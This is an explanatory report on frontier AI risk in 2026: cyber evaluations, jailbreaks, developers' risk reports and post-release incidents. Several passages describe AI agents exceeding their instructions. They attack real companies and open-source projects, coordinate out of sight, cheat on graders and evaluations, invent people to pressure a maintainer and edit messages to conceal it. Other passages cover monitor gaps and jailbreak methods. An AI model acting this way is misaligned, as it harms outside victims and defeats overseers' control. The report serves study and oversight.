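The most important fact for deciding on withdrawal is that the safeguards were switched off during the test. It therefore shows what an attacker could do after stealing the model's weights or breaking all of its cyber safeguards, but not how likely either event is. The British authorities did not call for the models' removal. Constantin reports that the NCSC told organisations to reassess their resilience, and Zorz (2026), in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*, reports that it urged them to revisit their risk assessments. The advice was sensible because fixing weaknesses helps whichever model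 an attacker uses, but it leaves the work to the potential victims, and many small organisations have nobody to do it.

### Attacks that nobody asked for

The cyber ranges measure what a model can do when told to attack. UK AISI also studies what models do without such an instruction. In its 2025 report, it said it had not yet found a model deliberately underperforming on a test unprompted. But by July 2026, it reported finding some form of cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations.

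Before GPT-6 Astra's release, the institute tested whether the model would go beyond its orders during a hacking exercise, in particular by attempting supply-chain attacks, in which an attacker reaches people by tampering with software they rely on. According to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026), other AI models simulated the entire exercise, including everything Astra appeared to touch, so no real system was at risk. The testers asked Astra only to complete a cyber evaluation. They switched off the classifiers that would normally block unauthorised attacks to see what the model would attempt.

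In UK AISI simulations, GPT-6 Astra created fake identities and put malicious code into simulated open-source projects. It carried out unauthorised attacks at a higher rate than GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.5. Press accounts differ on the rate, with one reporting attacks in 29.2% of simulations (Constantin, 2026, *GPT-6 Astra ran supply-chain attacks in 29.2% of UK AISI simulations*). The comparison with the older models is more informative than any single percentage, because the rate depends heavily on which scenarios the testers chose.

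UK AISI found that Astra behaved worse than Sol, whereas in OpenAI's own test Sol often tried to cheat by attacking nearby systems and Astra never did. Both results can be correct, since a model may behave well in one kind of situation and badly in another, or may recognise one of the tests as a test. But a developer that relied only on OpenAI's test would have concluded that the problem was shrinking. OpenAI later warned, with good reason, that its test did not establish Astra's reliability elsewhere.

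The institute had reason to use a simulation, because AI agents had taken action against real people and organisations in the July 2026 test with live internet access. UK AISI then suspended its highest-risk cyber evaluations, according to its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). It could resume most testing only around the start of October, after it had tightened its control over internet access and begun to monitor runs as they happened. OpenAI released Astra on 3 September, while the government's most realistic cyber tests were unavailable, which shows that a launch depends little on them.

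Checking customers' identities can limit misuse of a model's capabilities, but it does nothing about a model that exceeds its instructions while working for an honest customer. The relevant safeguards are restrictions on the model itself, such as limited internet access, monitoring that can stop an action, and required human approval for risky steps. If those failed, suspension would be easier to justify than it is for misuse, because the risk would arise with every customer, not only those with bad intentions.

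### How long safeguards hold

By December 2025, UK AISI's testers had found universal jailbreaks for every system whose safeguards they had tested. The jailbroken models gave forbidden information about as accurately as similarly capable models with no safeguards.

Breaking the safeguards had become much harder, at least for the best-defended products. UK AISI compared two leading systems released six months apart, both of which refused to help with biological weapons. An expert broke the first in ten minutes using a publicly known weakness. The second took more than seven hours and required a new jailbreak. UK AISI puts the increase at about 40 times and thinks a novice would take far longer than the expert.

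This progress was uneven. The testers broke some recent systems with basic methods that anybody could find, and they usually found it much easier to get help with other kinds of harm than with biological weapons. A model's capability explained only about a tenth of the variation in how well models resisted attack, although UK AISI had expected that more capable models might be harder to fool. The institute attributes most of the variation to how much work the developer puts into its defences. This is encouraging, because a company with weak safeguards can improve them without waiting for a scientific advance.

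In February 2026 UK AISI announced an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. Once a program can search for jailbreaks, the hours an expert needs to find one are a poor measure of security, although few attackers have the institute's skill. Developers have since strengthened their defences, and some later results are better, including those for Claude Fable 5 and GPT-6 Astra. But failing to find a jailbreak within a few weeks doesn't show that none exists.

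The UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, which announced the 2025 findings, presents them as a reason to keep working with companies on stronger safeguards. The *International AI Safety Report*, which more than 30 countries support, has a similar outlook. Its 2026 edition warns that pre-release test results do not reliably predict how useful or dangerous a model will be in practice. It also reports that skilled attackers still got through safeguards about half the time. By design, it makes no policy recommendations, so it does not advise on whether to withdraw any models.

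The EU's AI Office and China's Cyberspace Administration are regulators, with legal powers that the two testing institutes lack. Neither regulator appears to have published a comparable technical finding on how dangerous a named frontier model is.

### Chinese open-weight models

CAISI has paid particular attention to Chinese models whose weights anyone can download. In September 2025 it published an evaluation comparing three DeepSeek models with American models including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4. The best American model did better on almost every test, and the difference was largest in software engineering and cyberattack tasks, where it solved over 20% more. When CAISI used a common jailbreaking technique, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of plainly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. Software agents built on that DeepSeek model were on average 12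 times as likely as those built on the American models to follow malicious instructions hidden in the material they were working with.

The figure on hidden instructions matters to an honest business choosing a model, because an outsider could use such instructions to make the business's own software act against it. The jailbreak figure matters less than it seems, because users can train the refusals out of any open-weight model, so even perfect resistance to jailbreaks would not stop a determined attacker. CAISI has a mandate to advance American interests in AI, and its choice of rivals to examine reflects that. This is a reason to look for other measurements, but not to dismiss CAISI's numbers.

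In mid-2026 UK AISI tested two leading Chinese open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, on cyber tasks. They performed about as well as the best closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months. In July the two governments' institutes published a joint preliminary assessment of Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, and found that it trailed the leading American closed models in cyber capability.

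The gap may not stay this narrow. UK AISI cautions that it cannot predict from its measurement whether open-weight models will repeat the recent jumps in ability by Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. Those jumps may have depended on computing power or training methods that open-weight developers lack, or open-weight models may be only a few months behind, as before.

There is also no dependable way yet to make a downloadable model safe. Developers can leave dangerous material out of the training data so the model never learns it. UK AISI tested this approach on open-weight protein models and reported in October 2026 that it worked well and did little harm to the models' other abilities. But the protection did not necessarily survive further training, which anyone with the weights can do.

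### What follows if safeguards can be broken

UK AISI found universal jailbreaks in every system whose safeguards it had tested by the end of 2025. If a universal jailbreak were enough to justify withdrawal, all of these systems would have had to be withdrawn, including those too weak to be of much use to an attacker. A stronger case for withdrawal depends on who can break the safeguards and what they gain.

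Seven hours is a long time for a curious novice to spend getting past safeguards, but less than a day's work for a professional. Safeguards of this strength therefore suit the concern behind the 2025 biology classifications, which was that a person with little training might get step-by-step help. They are much less suited to stopping a state or an organised criminal group, which can employ experts and wait. Such attackers are also best able to use what GPT-6.2 Astra did in Zero Energy. A developer worried about them can't rely mainly on refusals and classifiers, and needs to limit who can access the model.

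OpenAI does this with GPT-6 Cyber and Anthropic with Mythos. If someone broke the safeguards on the public version of such a model and the developer could not repair them within days, it could close that version and keep serving vetted customers. For ordinary users this would be a withdrawal, but security teams could keep using the model to find flaws before attackers did.

UK AISI's main argument for safeguards supports this choice. The institute expects safeguards only to delay the spread of a dangerous ability, because the cost of building a model with any given ability falls quickly and some later developer will release one without safeguards. It argues that strong safeguards on the leading models create an "adaptation buffer", a period in which defenders know about an ability and attackers cannot yet easily use it. Withdrawing the model might lengthen that period, but defenders would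 lose one of the best tools for using that time.

How long the buffer lasts depends on open-weight models. If the gap of four to seven months held, a freely downloadable model would match GPT-6 Astra's cyber abilities between about January and April 2027. Until then, closing Astra to the public could deny attackers abilities they can't get from a downloadable model. Kimi K3 trailed the leading American models of July 2026, and GPT-5.6 Sol, which came out that month, failed every attempt at the Zero Energy network. Sol might have succeeded with more time, and nobody has published a test of Kimi K3 on Zero Energy, but the available evidence suggests that Astra gave attackers cyber abilities that no downloadable model offered.

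The argument is stronger for the biological abilities that UK AISI measured in 2024 and 2025, because open-weight models have had time to reach that level. Withdrawing a closed model for those abilities alone would probably prevent little harm. The case for closing public access to a model with broken safeguards is therefore strongest in the first months after the model gains a new ability. Once a downloadable model has the same ability, restricting or withdrawing the closed one will do little to protect people, who will then depend on the repairs defenders have already made.

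## Developers' overall risk ratings and the outside reviews of them

OpenAI's High and Critical labels describe what one model could do without safeguards. A risk report estimates the risk that remains with safeguards in place, and it covers everything a company runs, including models that only its own staff can use. It is therefore more relevant than a classification to whether a model should stay in service. Anthropic published two risk reports in 2026, in February and August, and rated no risk higher than "low".

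Anthropic described the February report as an assessment of its "activities as a whole". GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that the company's policy commits it to a new report every three to six months. The reports cover only catastrophes, such as threats to human survival or to the stability of global systems, so a "low" rating does not cover ordinary crime or most accidents. The ratings also have no numbers attached, and Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, doubts that any strict definition separates "very low" from "low".

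| Risk | February 2026 | August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Misalignment in high-stakes settings ("sabotage" in February) | Very low but not negligible | Low |
| Automated research and development | Very low | Low |
| Known chemical and biological weapons | Very low but not negligible; later corrected to low | Low |
| Novel chemical and biological weapons | Low, with substantial uncertainty | Low, with substantial uncertainty |

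Cyberattacks have no rating because Anthropic assesses them under a separate document, its Frontier Compliance Framework. ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) notes that cyber incidents still changed the August report more than anything else did.

OpenAI also judges residual risk, but for one model at a time, as it did when it released GPT-6 Astra. Neither OpenAI nor Google appears to publish a regular rating of everything it runs, and The Next Web wrote in August that no rival had published anything comparable about its own safeguards. The nearest equivalent is an outside review, METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which describes a pilot assessment of AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR looked at whether the agents could escape their developers' control and whether they would attempt harmful actions. In a progress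 report, METR (2026) plotted incidents by how far an agent had knowingly exceeded its instructions and how deceptive it had been.

### Why the misalignment rating rose

The August report defines a model as misaligned if it is computing something that a well-informed, reasonable person would find unethical, illegal or contrary to Anthropic's written principles for it, and this could affect what the model does. The definition excludes honest mistakes. Anthropic lists eight ways misalignment could lead to catastrophe, such as a model sabotaging safety research, hiding flaws in code, or copying itself out of the company's systems.

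Anthropic divides the risk into misalignment it knows about, unknown misalignment that affects a model's behaviour in most situations, and unknown misalignment that appears only in particular situations. For each kind, it reasons that

expected harm = chance of the misalignment × harm it would cause × share of that harm that safeguards would fail to stop

The formula is correct, but Mowshowitz objects that nobody knows how to measure its terms. Anthropic gives verbal judgements of them. It thinks its models are unlikely to be good at acting covertly, because they reason poorly without writing their thoughts down and are bad at disguising their actions. It considers unknown, pervasive misalignment "very unlikely". It also expects its monitoring to catch most serious attempts at harm, because a model would have to think about its plan at length.

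Anthropic raised the rating to "low" after its models attacked real systems during cyber tests. It wrote that its arguments "likely still support a designation of 'very low'", but it made the change as a precaution because it had not yet reviewed the records of the most serious test, run by UK AISI. Anthropic leaves deliberately engineered misalignment, such as a flaw that somebody trains into a model on purpose, out of the main analysis because it rates that risk "low". Mowshowitz thinks this rating had already ruled out "very low" for the overall risk, since a total can't be smaller than one of its parts. He would be inclined to rate it "medium".

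The argument depends heavily on Anthropic noticing when a model misbehaves, and the August report gives several reasons to doubt it will. According to ai.rud.is, one monitor checks a quarter of the coding-agent requests that might lead to an important action, but only one in 500 of the other internal requests that involve software tools. A second stage removes false alarms and leaves researchers with about 50 cases a week to read. Mowshowitz notes that in two instances this stage also discarded most of the true alarms.

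In one incident, an Anthropic employee gave an agent a broad task on a sensitive computing cluster. The agent started other agents that skipped permission checks, and one of them deleted many jobs. Anthropic did not log this employee's AI use, and staff discovered the agents only because of the damage.

Anthropic also found that its scoring system had sometimes received models' written reasoning during training, in 5.1% of training episodes for Mythos Preview and 2.7% for Fable 5 and Mythos 5. A model trained this way can learn to write reasoning that scores well, which makes the reasoning less useful for catching misbehaviour. Anthropic believes the error made Mythos Preview's reasoning substantially less useful for this purpose.

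Anthropic had Mythos 5 review the misalignment chapter before publication, with access to internal messages and documents, which The Next Web reports took the model 24 minutes. Its review described the chapter as largely faithful, but one part as "more reassuring than the full record supports". It also objected that Anthropic had blacked out an entire incident that was among the most informative about how its models behave. Anthropic called the criticisms fair and said that, with more time, it would have been worthwhile to address two of them in more detail. A Claude model is not an independent judge of Claude models, but these criticisms deserve weight because Anthropic accepted them.

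Anthropic gave the same rating, "low", to Claude Mythos 5.2 in November. Help Net Security reported that in a deliberately weakened test environment, Mythos 5.2 used credentials or files from outside the environment in 3.1% of scenarios, compared with 39% for Mythos 5. Some of this improvement may not carry over to ordinary work, because Mythos 5.2 wrote more often than other recent Claude models that it might be in a test.

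### The contractor classifier gap

The biggest safeguard failure in the August report concerned biological weapons. Anthropic began running biology classifiers in May 2025, but until April 2026 they did not cover the outside contractors who talk to its models and rate their answers to produce training data. About 50,000 people had access without the classifiers, and they generated about 133 million exchanges. A software setting meant for internal use had turned off both the blocking and the log of what the classifiers would have caught, so the records did not show the problem.

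The companies that supplied the contractors were responsible for vetting them. Many had no screening that could have kept out even the relatively unskilled attackers the classifiers are meant to stop. Anthropic conceded that such an attacker could probably have got a job at one of these companies, for instance in red-teaming, where people are paid to try to make a model misbehave.

Anthropic then used Claude Sonnet 5 to search everything the contractors had typed, and the model flagged 1,197 conversations as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams and 378 from red-teaming exercises. Staff read the other 62 and found no clearly concerning misuse, though a handful of conversations might have had both harmful and legitimate uses. Anthropic concluded that the gap was very unlikely to have raised the real-world risk, partly because most of the conversations were short and a weapon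 maker would need help over many weeks.

That conclusion is probably right, but the review was weakest where an attacker was most likely to hide. Staff read only 30 of the red-teaming conversations, although Anthropic had named red-teaming as a job an attacker could have used to get in.

Anthropic corrected its February rating for known weapons from "very low" to "low" because the earlier report had not considered the contractors' platforms. It also wrote that the discovery suggested an "increased likelihood of other, similar issues unknown to us". It had already found another issue on the same platforms, where a few contractors had exploited a flaw to obtain a key that let them use other models. These included Mythos Preview, which they could use without biology classifiers for about two weeks. Anthropic ended this access within 90 minutes of learning about it.

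Neither failure was a good reason to withdraw the models from everyone, because Anthropic could cut off the contractors until their classifiers were running. But the gap weakens the February rating as evidence. Anthropic had rated the risk "very low" in good faith, but it had assumed that a safeguard was running when it wasn't running for tens of thousands of people.

Mowshowitz reports that Anthropic estimated the danger of novel weapons from three probabilities: a 1% to 10% chance that a given well-resourced group attempts such a weapon, a 1% to 10% chance that an attempt succeeds, and a 5% to 20% chance per decade that somebody then uses the weapon or releases it by accident. Multiplying these gives a risk of between 1 in 200,000 and 1 in 500 for each group. Anthropic treats 1 in 50 per decade as a high estimate of the overall risk and cites others as low as 1 in 20,000. About ten such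 groups would produce that range.

Mowshowitz thinks several of these figures are too low, especially for accidental release, and doubts that the top of such an uncertain range is a high estimate. Even a 1 in 50 chance per decade is a large risk for an event that Anthropic expects to be at least ten times as damaging as Covid-19.

### Automated AI research

Anthropic also rates the risk that AI will speed up research, including research on AI itself, more than people can handle. In the most extreme version, automated research produces an effective scale-up of 1,000 to 10 billion times within a year. Anthropic sets its threshold much lower, at the point where automation doubles the pace of AI progress, and treats reaching it as an early warning that the larger danger may be approaching.

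In August, Anthropic judged that it had not reached the threshold, but it was less confident than before. Claude was writing a large majority of the code merged into the company's production systems, and Anthropic thought this had made its research significantly faster, though not yet twice as fast. Its clearest tests no longer showed improvements because the models already scored so high on them.

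CoBench, a newer test, measures what share of past research problems at Anthropic a model can diagnose. Mythos 5 scored 50.3%, and Model 2, an unreleased model that Anthropic uses internally, scored 62.8%. Anthropic thinks a model that could fully replace its research staff would score about 85%, but a model could make research dangerously fast well before it could replace all of them.

Withdrawing Claude from customers would do little to reduce this risk at Anthropic, because the risk comes mainly from the company's own use of its models, including Model 2, which was never on sale.

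### Absolute and marginal risk

Anthropic's reports assess both the marginal risk and the absolute risk of each danger. Absolute risk is the risk there would be across the industry if every developer had models and practices like Anthropic's. The two measures can lead to opposite conclusions about whether to withdraw a model.

Suppose that five companies sell equally capable models with equally good safeguards. (All the numbers in this example are invented.) An attacker needs only one model, so the chance of a catastrophe is 2% a year if a single company sells one. Each further model adds 0.1 percentage points, because an attacker who fails to break one company's safeguards can try another's. With all five on sale, the yearly chance is

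2% + (4 × 0.1%) = 2.4%

Now suppose that the highest acceptable absolute risk is 1% a year. Company A's rivals have models and safeguards just like its own, so its absolute risk is the full 2.4%, more than twice the limit. But if A withdraws its model, the chance of a catastrophe falls only to 2.3%. A's marginal risk is therefore 0.1 percentage points, which would pass a rule that allowed each company to add 0.2.

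Under the absolute limit, A has to improve its safeguards or withdraw its model. Under the marginal limit, A and the other four companies can all carry on as before. The five companies' marginal risks add up to only 0.5 percentage points, so no company is held responsible for the other 1.9, even though the whole 2.4% would disappear if all five withdrew.

Marginal risk is therefore the better guide when one company decides alone, or when a government can regulate only one company, because it is the risk that withdrawing that company's model would remove. Absolute risk is the better basis for a rule that binds every developer. If a model's absolute risk is too high but its marginal risk is low, its developer can cite the low marginal risk as a reason not to withdraw the model alone, but not as a reason to oppose a rule that also binds its competitors.

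The example also depends on attackers being able to switch from one model to another, which doesn't apply to misalignment. If each of the five companies had a separate 0.5% yearly chance that its own model would cause a catastrophe through misalignment, the total would be about 2.5%. A could remove about a fifth of that by giving up its model, so its marginal risk would be nearly as large as the risk its model posed alone. But A would have to stop using the model internally, and withdrawing it only from customers might achieve little. Anthropic considers catastrophic harm from customers' use of a misaligned model unlikely compared with harm from its own use.

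### What METR concluded

METR has reviewed Anthropic's risk assessments since the company piloted the format in 2025. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) found a "very low, but not fully negligible" risk that misaligned models would contribute to a catastrophe. METR saw a fuller version than the public did and could request information from many parts of the company. METR disagreed on some details but accepted the conclusion, according to an Anthropic researcher's account in *Lessons Learned from the First Misalignment Safety Case*.

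In May 2026, METR was more critical of the February report's chapter on automated research, which rated the risk "very low". METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) states, "We do not think the report adequately supports its conclusion." METR (2026) published an updated review alongside the original because it expected Anthropic to revise the chapter.

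In METR's October review of the August misalignment chapter, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) tended to agree that the risk was low. They based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities, and less on the safeguards or the training meant to make the models behave well. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version also led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

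METR accepted the rating but rejected much of the argument for it. METR's reviewers, Jurkovic and colleagues, describe their review as "relatively lightweight" and based it solely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or removed any part of the text, but it removed nothing, and METR did not change its conclusions.

METR had much better access for its November review of the chapter on automated research, including to extensive unpublished data. In *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the models of mid-July was low. But it found it plausible that the models had already crossed the early-warning threshold, while Anthropic had judged that they had not. The disagreement matters because Anthropic's policy ties stronger precautions to that threshold.

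METR's reason for accepting the misalignment rating, limited capability, may not last. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warn in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities that matter for AI research are also becoming harder to measure. Limited capability is a good reason to think a model is safe only while testers can tell that its capabilities are limited.

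### Other objections and Anthropic's replies

METR's independence is also in dispute. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR has too few staff and that Anthropic can take away any authority it has. Gyges also cites METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to AI company employees, and that it works from a research centre that hosts some of them. The objection about authority is correct, since METR can't order Anthropic to do anything. The objection about independence is less convincing, because METR publicly rejected Anthropic's reasoning in May and again in October, which a reviewer beholden to Anthropic would have been unlikely to do.

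Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that even a more independent reviewer would lack settled methods for measuring whether a powerful model might try to undermine human control. A model may also do well on the tests only because the company trained it in a way that taught it to. Companies rarely make claims about risk in a form that anyone could clearly verify or refute. For example, an auditor can't check whether misalignment is "very unlikely" in the way they can check whether a classifier was running.

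Redwood Research's *Risk reports need to address deployment-time spread of misalignment* criticises developers' risk reports for leaving out the danger that a model might behave well in testing but become misaligned while in use. The misalignment could then spread between copies of the model that share memory or access to each other's work. Apart from one earlier Anthropic report on Claude Mythos, companies had not explicitly discussed this danger.

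In a letter, the Office of Rep. Casar, a member of the US Congress, questioned whether Anthropic would have noticed its own incidents. The earliest one known at the time happened in April 2026 and went undetected for about three months. Anthropic began reviewing its test records two days after OpenAI disclosed a similar failure, and the office found nothing to suggest that Anthropic's own systems would ever have caught the problem.

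Anthropic responded mainly by searching its records more thoroughly. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the company's first search missed an incident from January, and that a later scan of about 481 million records found the four known incidents again and no others as serious. In October, Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) covered the records that the company had not reviewed before it published the August rating. Anthropic also committed in September to giving outside evaluators such as METR ongoing access similar to an employee's. This should help with the shortage of information, though Anthropic could still end the arrangement. Since April, the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust has had the power to request an outside review of a risk report. It had not used that power for the August report.

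### Whether a "low" rating is a reason to keep a model

Anthropic's ratings deserve some trust despite its commercial interest in them, because the company raised several, corrected one it had already published, and disclosed an embarrassing failure that outsiders might never have found. But it has not said what rating would make it withdraw a model, and none of the changes required it to stop selling one. Anthropic also concluded in February that its development and deployment of AI passed a cost-benefit test, because they kept the company in a position to do useful things. That reasoning supports Anthropic staying in business, but it gives little help in deciding whether any one model should stay on sale.

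METR's two reviews of the August report cover misalignment and automated research, where most of the danger comes from Anthropic's own use of its models. METR's support therefore matters less to the case for withdrawing a public model, which depends more on whether customers could misuse the model to make weapons. METR did not examine that question in these reviews. The outside researchers who studied Anthropic's later decision on Mythos 5.1 complained that the company had disclosed no independent assessment of the model's chemical and biological abilities.

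METR's reasoning is also a stronger argument for keeping an old model available than for releasing a new one. If Mythos 5 was safe in July mainly because it was not capable enough to cause a catastrophe, it was probably still safe in October, although better software around a model can make it somewhat more capable. A successor may not have the same limits. By the time METR published its October review, Anthropic had released Claude Opus 5.5, and Mythos 5.2 followed within three weeks.

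A partly confirmed "low" rating is therefore a reasonable basis for keeping a hosted model in service while nobody has found a serious failure of its safeguards, because the developer can still restrict or suspend the model if someone does. The same rating would be a poor basis for publishing the model's weights. Anthropic took eleven months to discover that one of its safeguards was off, and a developer that made a similar discovery after releasing the weights could not take them back.

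## Misuse and incidents recorded after release

By December 2026, enough incidents had been recorded to check developers' forecasts against events. People had used Claude for espionage, extortion and weapons work, and AI agents had broken into the systems of companies that had no part in testing them. The misuse involved models on public sale with the usual safeguards running, while the most serious unwanted actions by models happened during tests with important safeguards switched off.

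### Espionage and crime

In mid-September 2025, Anthropic caught a group using Claude Code, its programming agent, to attack about 30 organisations. The Hacker News (2025) lists technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies among the targets. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes the attacks to a Chinese state-sponsored group and estimates that Claude did 80 to 90% of the work. The attackers had told Claude that it was helping a security firm with defensive testing. A few of the intrusions succeeded, but some passwords that Claude reported stealing did not work.

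Anthropic banned the accounts used in the attack but kept Claude Code on sale. According to The National CIO Review's *Claude at the Center of the First Documented AI-Driven Cyberattack*, the company also notified the affected organisations, shared its findings with government agencies and added classifiers to catch similar attacks.

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. By then, criminals and lone individuals had adopted the methods of the 2025 campaign. One group, whose methods and targets match Russian state espionage, went after more than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe. It stole over 300,000 national identity records from a government authority in North Africa. Whenever security software detected the group's malware, AI agents rewrote it until it evaded detection.

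Suspected affiliates of the criminal collective ShinyHunters stole data and demanded money to keep it private. They took more than a terabyte from one technology provider, including millions of payment card records. In a separate fraud, a Chinese app studio used Claude to pose as more than 4,700 invented people on dating apps and chat with at least 25,000 real users in two weeks.

OpenAI has published similar reports since February 2024. In *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025), it said it had disrupted more than 40 networks and that attackers mostly used its models to do familiar things faster. But speed can matter a great deal. Anthropic describes individuals attacking many victims in campaigns that would have taken a skilled team a year earlier.

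These are serious crimes, but the known damage is far below OpenAI's bar for severe harm.

### Work on weapons and pathogens

Anthropic also found six groups or individuals using Claude for conventional weapons programmes, three in China, two in Russia and one in Yemen. The group in Yemen used it to write guidance software for rockets and missiles. Claude's safeguards blocked many of the requests but not all, partly because the group hid its purpose and split the work across sessions. The group test-fired a guided rocket, apparently without success, and within hours asked Claude what had gone wrong. Anthropic banned the accounts and has since launched classifiers for explosives and weapons development. But the group had already built simulation tools that run without Claude, which it could keep using after a ban or a withdrawal of the model.

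The report's five biological cases are harder to judge because they involve working scientists, and Anthropic does not claim any of them meant harm. It was worried because the research could also serve a weapons programme, several of the projects had state backing, and the users had disguised their locations to get around its regional restrictions.

In one case, a platform gave dozens of life scientists covert access to Claude. Anthropic's classifier blocked a request for help with a grant application for research, planned for a military research institute, that would make a mosquito-borne virus more transmissible and better at evading immunity. In another case, a researcher spent weeks planning experiments on how bird flu adapts to mammals. The classifiers prevented the researcher from using Anthropic's stronger models for this, so the researcher used Claude Sonnet 4 and then Claude Haiku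 4.5. Anthropic thinks these models gave limited, mostly clerical help.

The classifiers did much less in the other three cases. In about an hour, Claude Opus 5 drafted a complete grant application on how the virus family that includes smallpox evades the immune system. Two projects on toxins also went ahead largely unimpeded. Anthropic had designed the classifiers to stop novices from making known weapons, but these users were experts studying new compounds that could become medicines or poisons.

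The cases Anthropic chose to publish involve trained people with laboratories, whereas the 2025 classifications were about novices. Anthropic concludes that a classifier can't reliably distinguish good purposes from bad ones at this level, and that advanced biological abilities can be offered safely only through programmes for trusted users. That seems right, but such programmes are only as reliable as their identity checks, and the users in these cases had already got past Anthropic's regional blocks.

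### Why bans did not lead to withdrawals

Anthropic and OpenAI responded to these cases by banning accounts, adding classifiers and notifying other companies or the authorities. Neither company appears to have withdrawn a model as a result.

Bans alone are a weak remedy. Anthropic banned the accounts behind the covert biology platform in May 2026, but the operator returned within days under new identities. The same case suggests that withdrawing Claude would also have achieved little, because the operator had built a system that sent requests to a rival's more permissive model whenever Claude was likely to refuse them. For these users, the share of the remaining harm that attackers could not cause with a substitute (*m* in the earlier calculation) was evidently well below one.

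Anthropic retired Sonnet 4 while the bird flu researcher's work was under way, and the researcher switched to another Claude model. Users could do the same after any withdrawal that leaves comparable models on sale.

Other developers can also copy a deployed model by training on its responses. Anthropic says that operators affiliated with Alibaba collected over 151 million exchanges with Claude between May and July 2026 to train their own models. Anthropic's research suggests that a model trained this way can gain dangerous abilities even if few of the exchanges concern biology or hacking, and Claude's safeguards do not carry over to it. Withdrawing Claude would stop further copying but would not undo the copying that has already happened.

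Anthropic found no malicious cyber activity on its most capable models, Fable and Mythos. This is mildly encouraging, because it is what one would expect if Fable's strict classifiers and the background checks for Mythos were working. The record is short, though, because Fable 5 only came out in June and the period covered ended in August.

### The Hugging Face incident

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains how a test of hacking skill became a real attack in July 2026. Hugging Face runs a website where developers share AI models and data. OpenAI was running a test called ExploitGym, which has 898 tasks that require a model to exploit a piece of software and retrieve a hidden answer. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the tasks, and some may have no solution.

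Agents stuck on these tasks found previously unknown flaws in a service that was only supposed to supply them with software packages. They used the service to reach the internet and to leave messages for one another, although OpenAI had meant them to work separately. Then they looked for answers on other companies' systems. They ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers, gained full control of one and obtained a limited amount of private data.

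Most of the agents already had the answers they needed. They kept attacking because they had read online that the grader also checked whether a model had solved the task in the intended way, and they were trying to pass that check. OpenAI's version did not check this, so the attack did not help them.

Some agents refused to join in. Another hesitated because nobody had authorised an attack on a real company, but went ahead when a fellow agent posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline.

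A research model that OpenAI never intended to release caused most of the damage. GPT-5.6 Sol also took part, copying some private test data into a public dataset. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI says its own AI models broke out of testing* (2026) notes that Sol was OpenAI's latest publicly available model. Both models ran with reduced cyber refusals and without the monitoring that OpenAI applied to much of its other internal work.

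OpenAI had some warning. In late May, a team had seen agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet, but the leaders who handled a related outage in July did not know how significant this was. Fortune (2026) reported that Sol had also tried to cheat in METR's tests so often that METR could not confidently assess its abilities.

OpenAI quarantined the research model's weights, paused some training and kept selling Sol. Its later experiments give some support to that choice. When OpenAI repeated the test, adding the instructions and software that surround the model in ChatGPT could cut the rate of attacks on infrastructure more than a hundredfold. OpenAI also calculated that its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face.

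### Intrusions by Claude, Gemini and Meta's model

On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed that it had found three similar intrusions among 141,006 test runs, and it added a fourth in September. The security company Irregular had built the test environments. According to its instructions, Claude had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left it connected.

Anthropic considered the Claude Mythos 5 incident the most worrying. The model published a malicious package in a public software repository, 15 systems installed it, and Mythos 5 used credentials from one of them to enter a security company's database. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company with the same name as its fictional target, downloading user data and deleting records. An unreleased research model broke into outside accounts but stopped after identifying them as real. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside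 systems after it could not abort its task.

Meta and Google made similar admissions. CNN reported Meta's admission in *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* (2026), and The Indian Express reported in September that Google's Gemini had entered three companies' systems.

### The UK AISI incident

UK AISI discovered its own incident on 28 July, when security staff noticed data leaving a test system through Tor, a network that disguises the origin of internet traffic. AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs of a hacking exercise with seven models. In ten runs, an agent acted against real people or organisations without permission. This happened in nine of Mythos 5's 43 runs, one of GPT-5.6 Sol's 35, and none of the other five models' 44.

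In the most serious case, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a public open-source project and invented several people to press the maintainer to accept it. When someone challenged the code, the model edited its earlier messages to make them look harmless. The maintainer rejected the code, and the institute found no resulting harm. But it admits that in several cases only the alertness of individuals prevented harm.

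The institute had given the models internet access on purpose and switched off their cyber classifiers. Some tasks also contained mistakes that made the intended solution look impossible. That doesn't fully explain the behaviour, because agents sometimes acted this way even when they had everything they needed.

| Where it happened | Models | Who could use them | Safeguards off | Known harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
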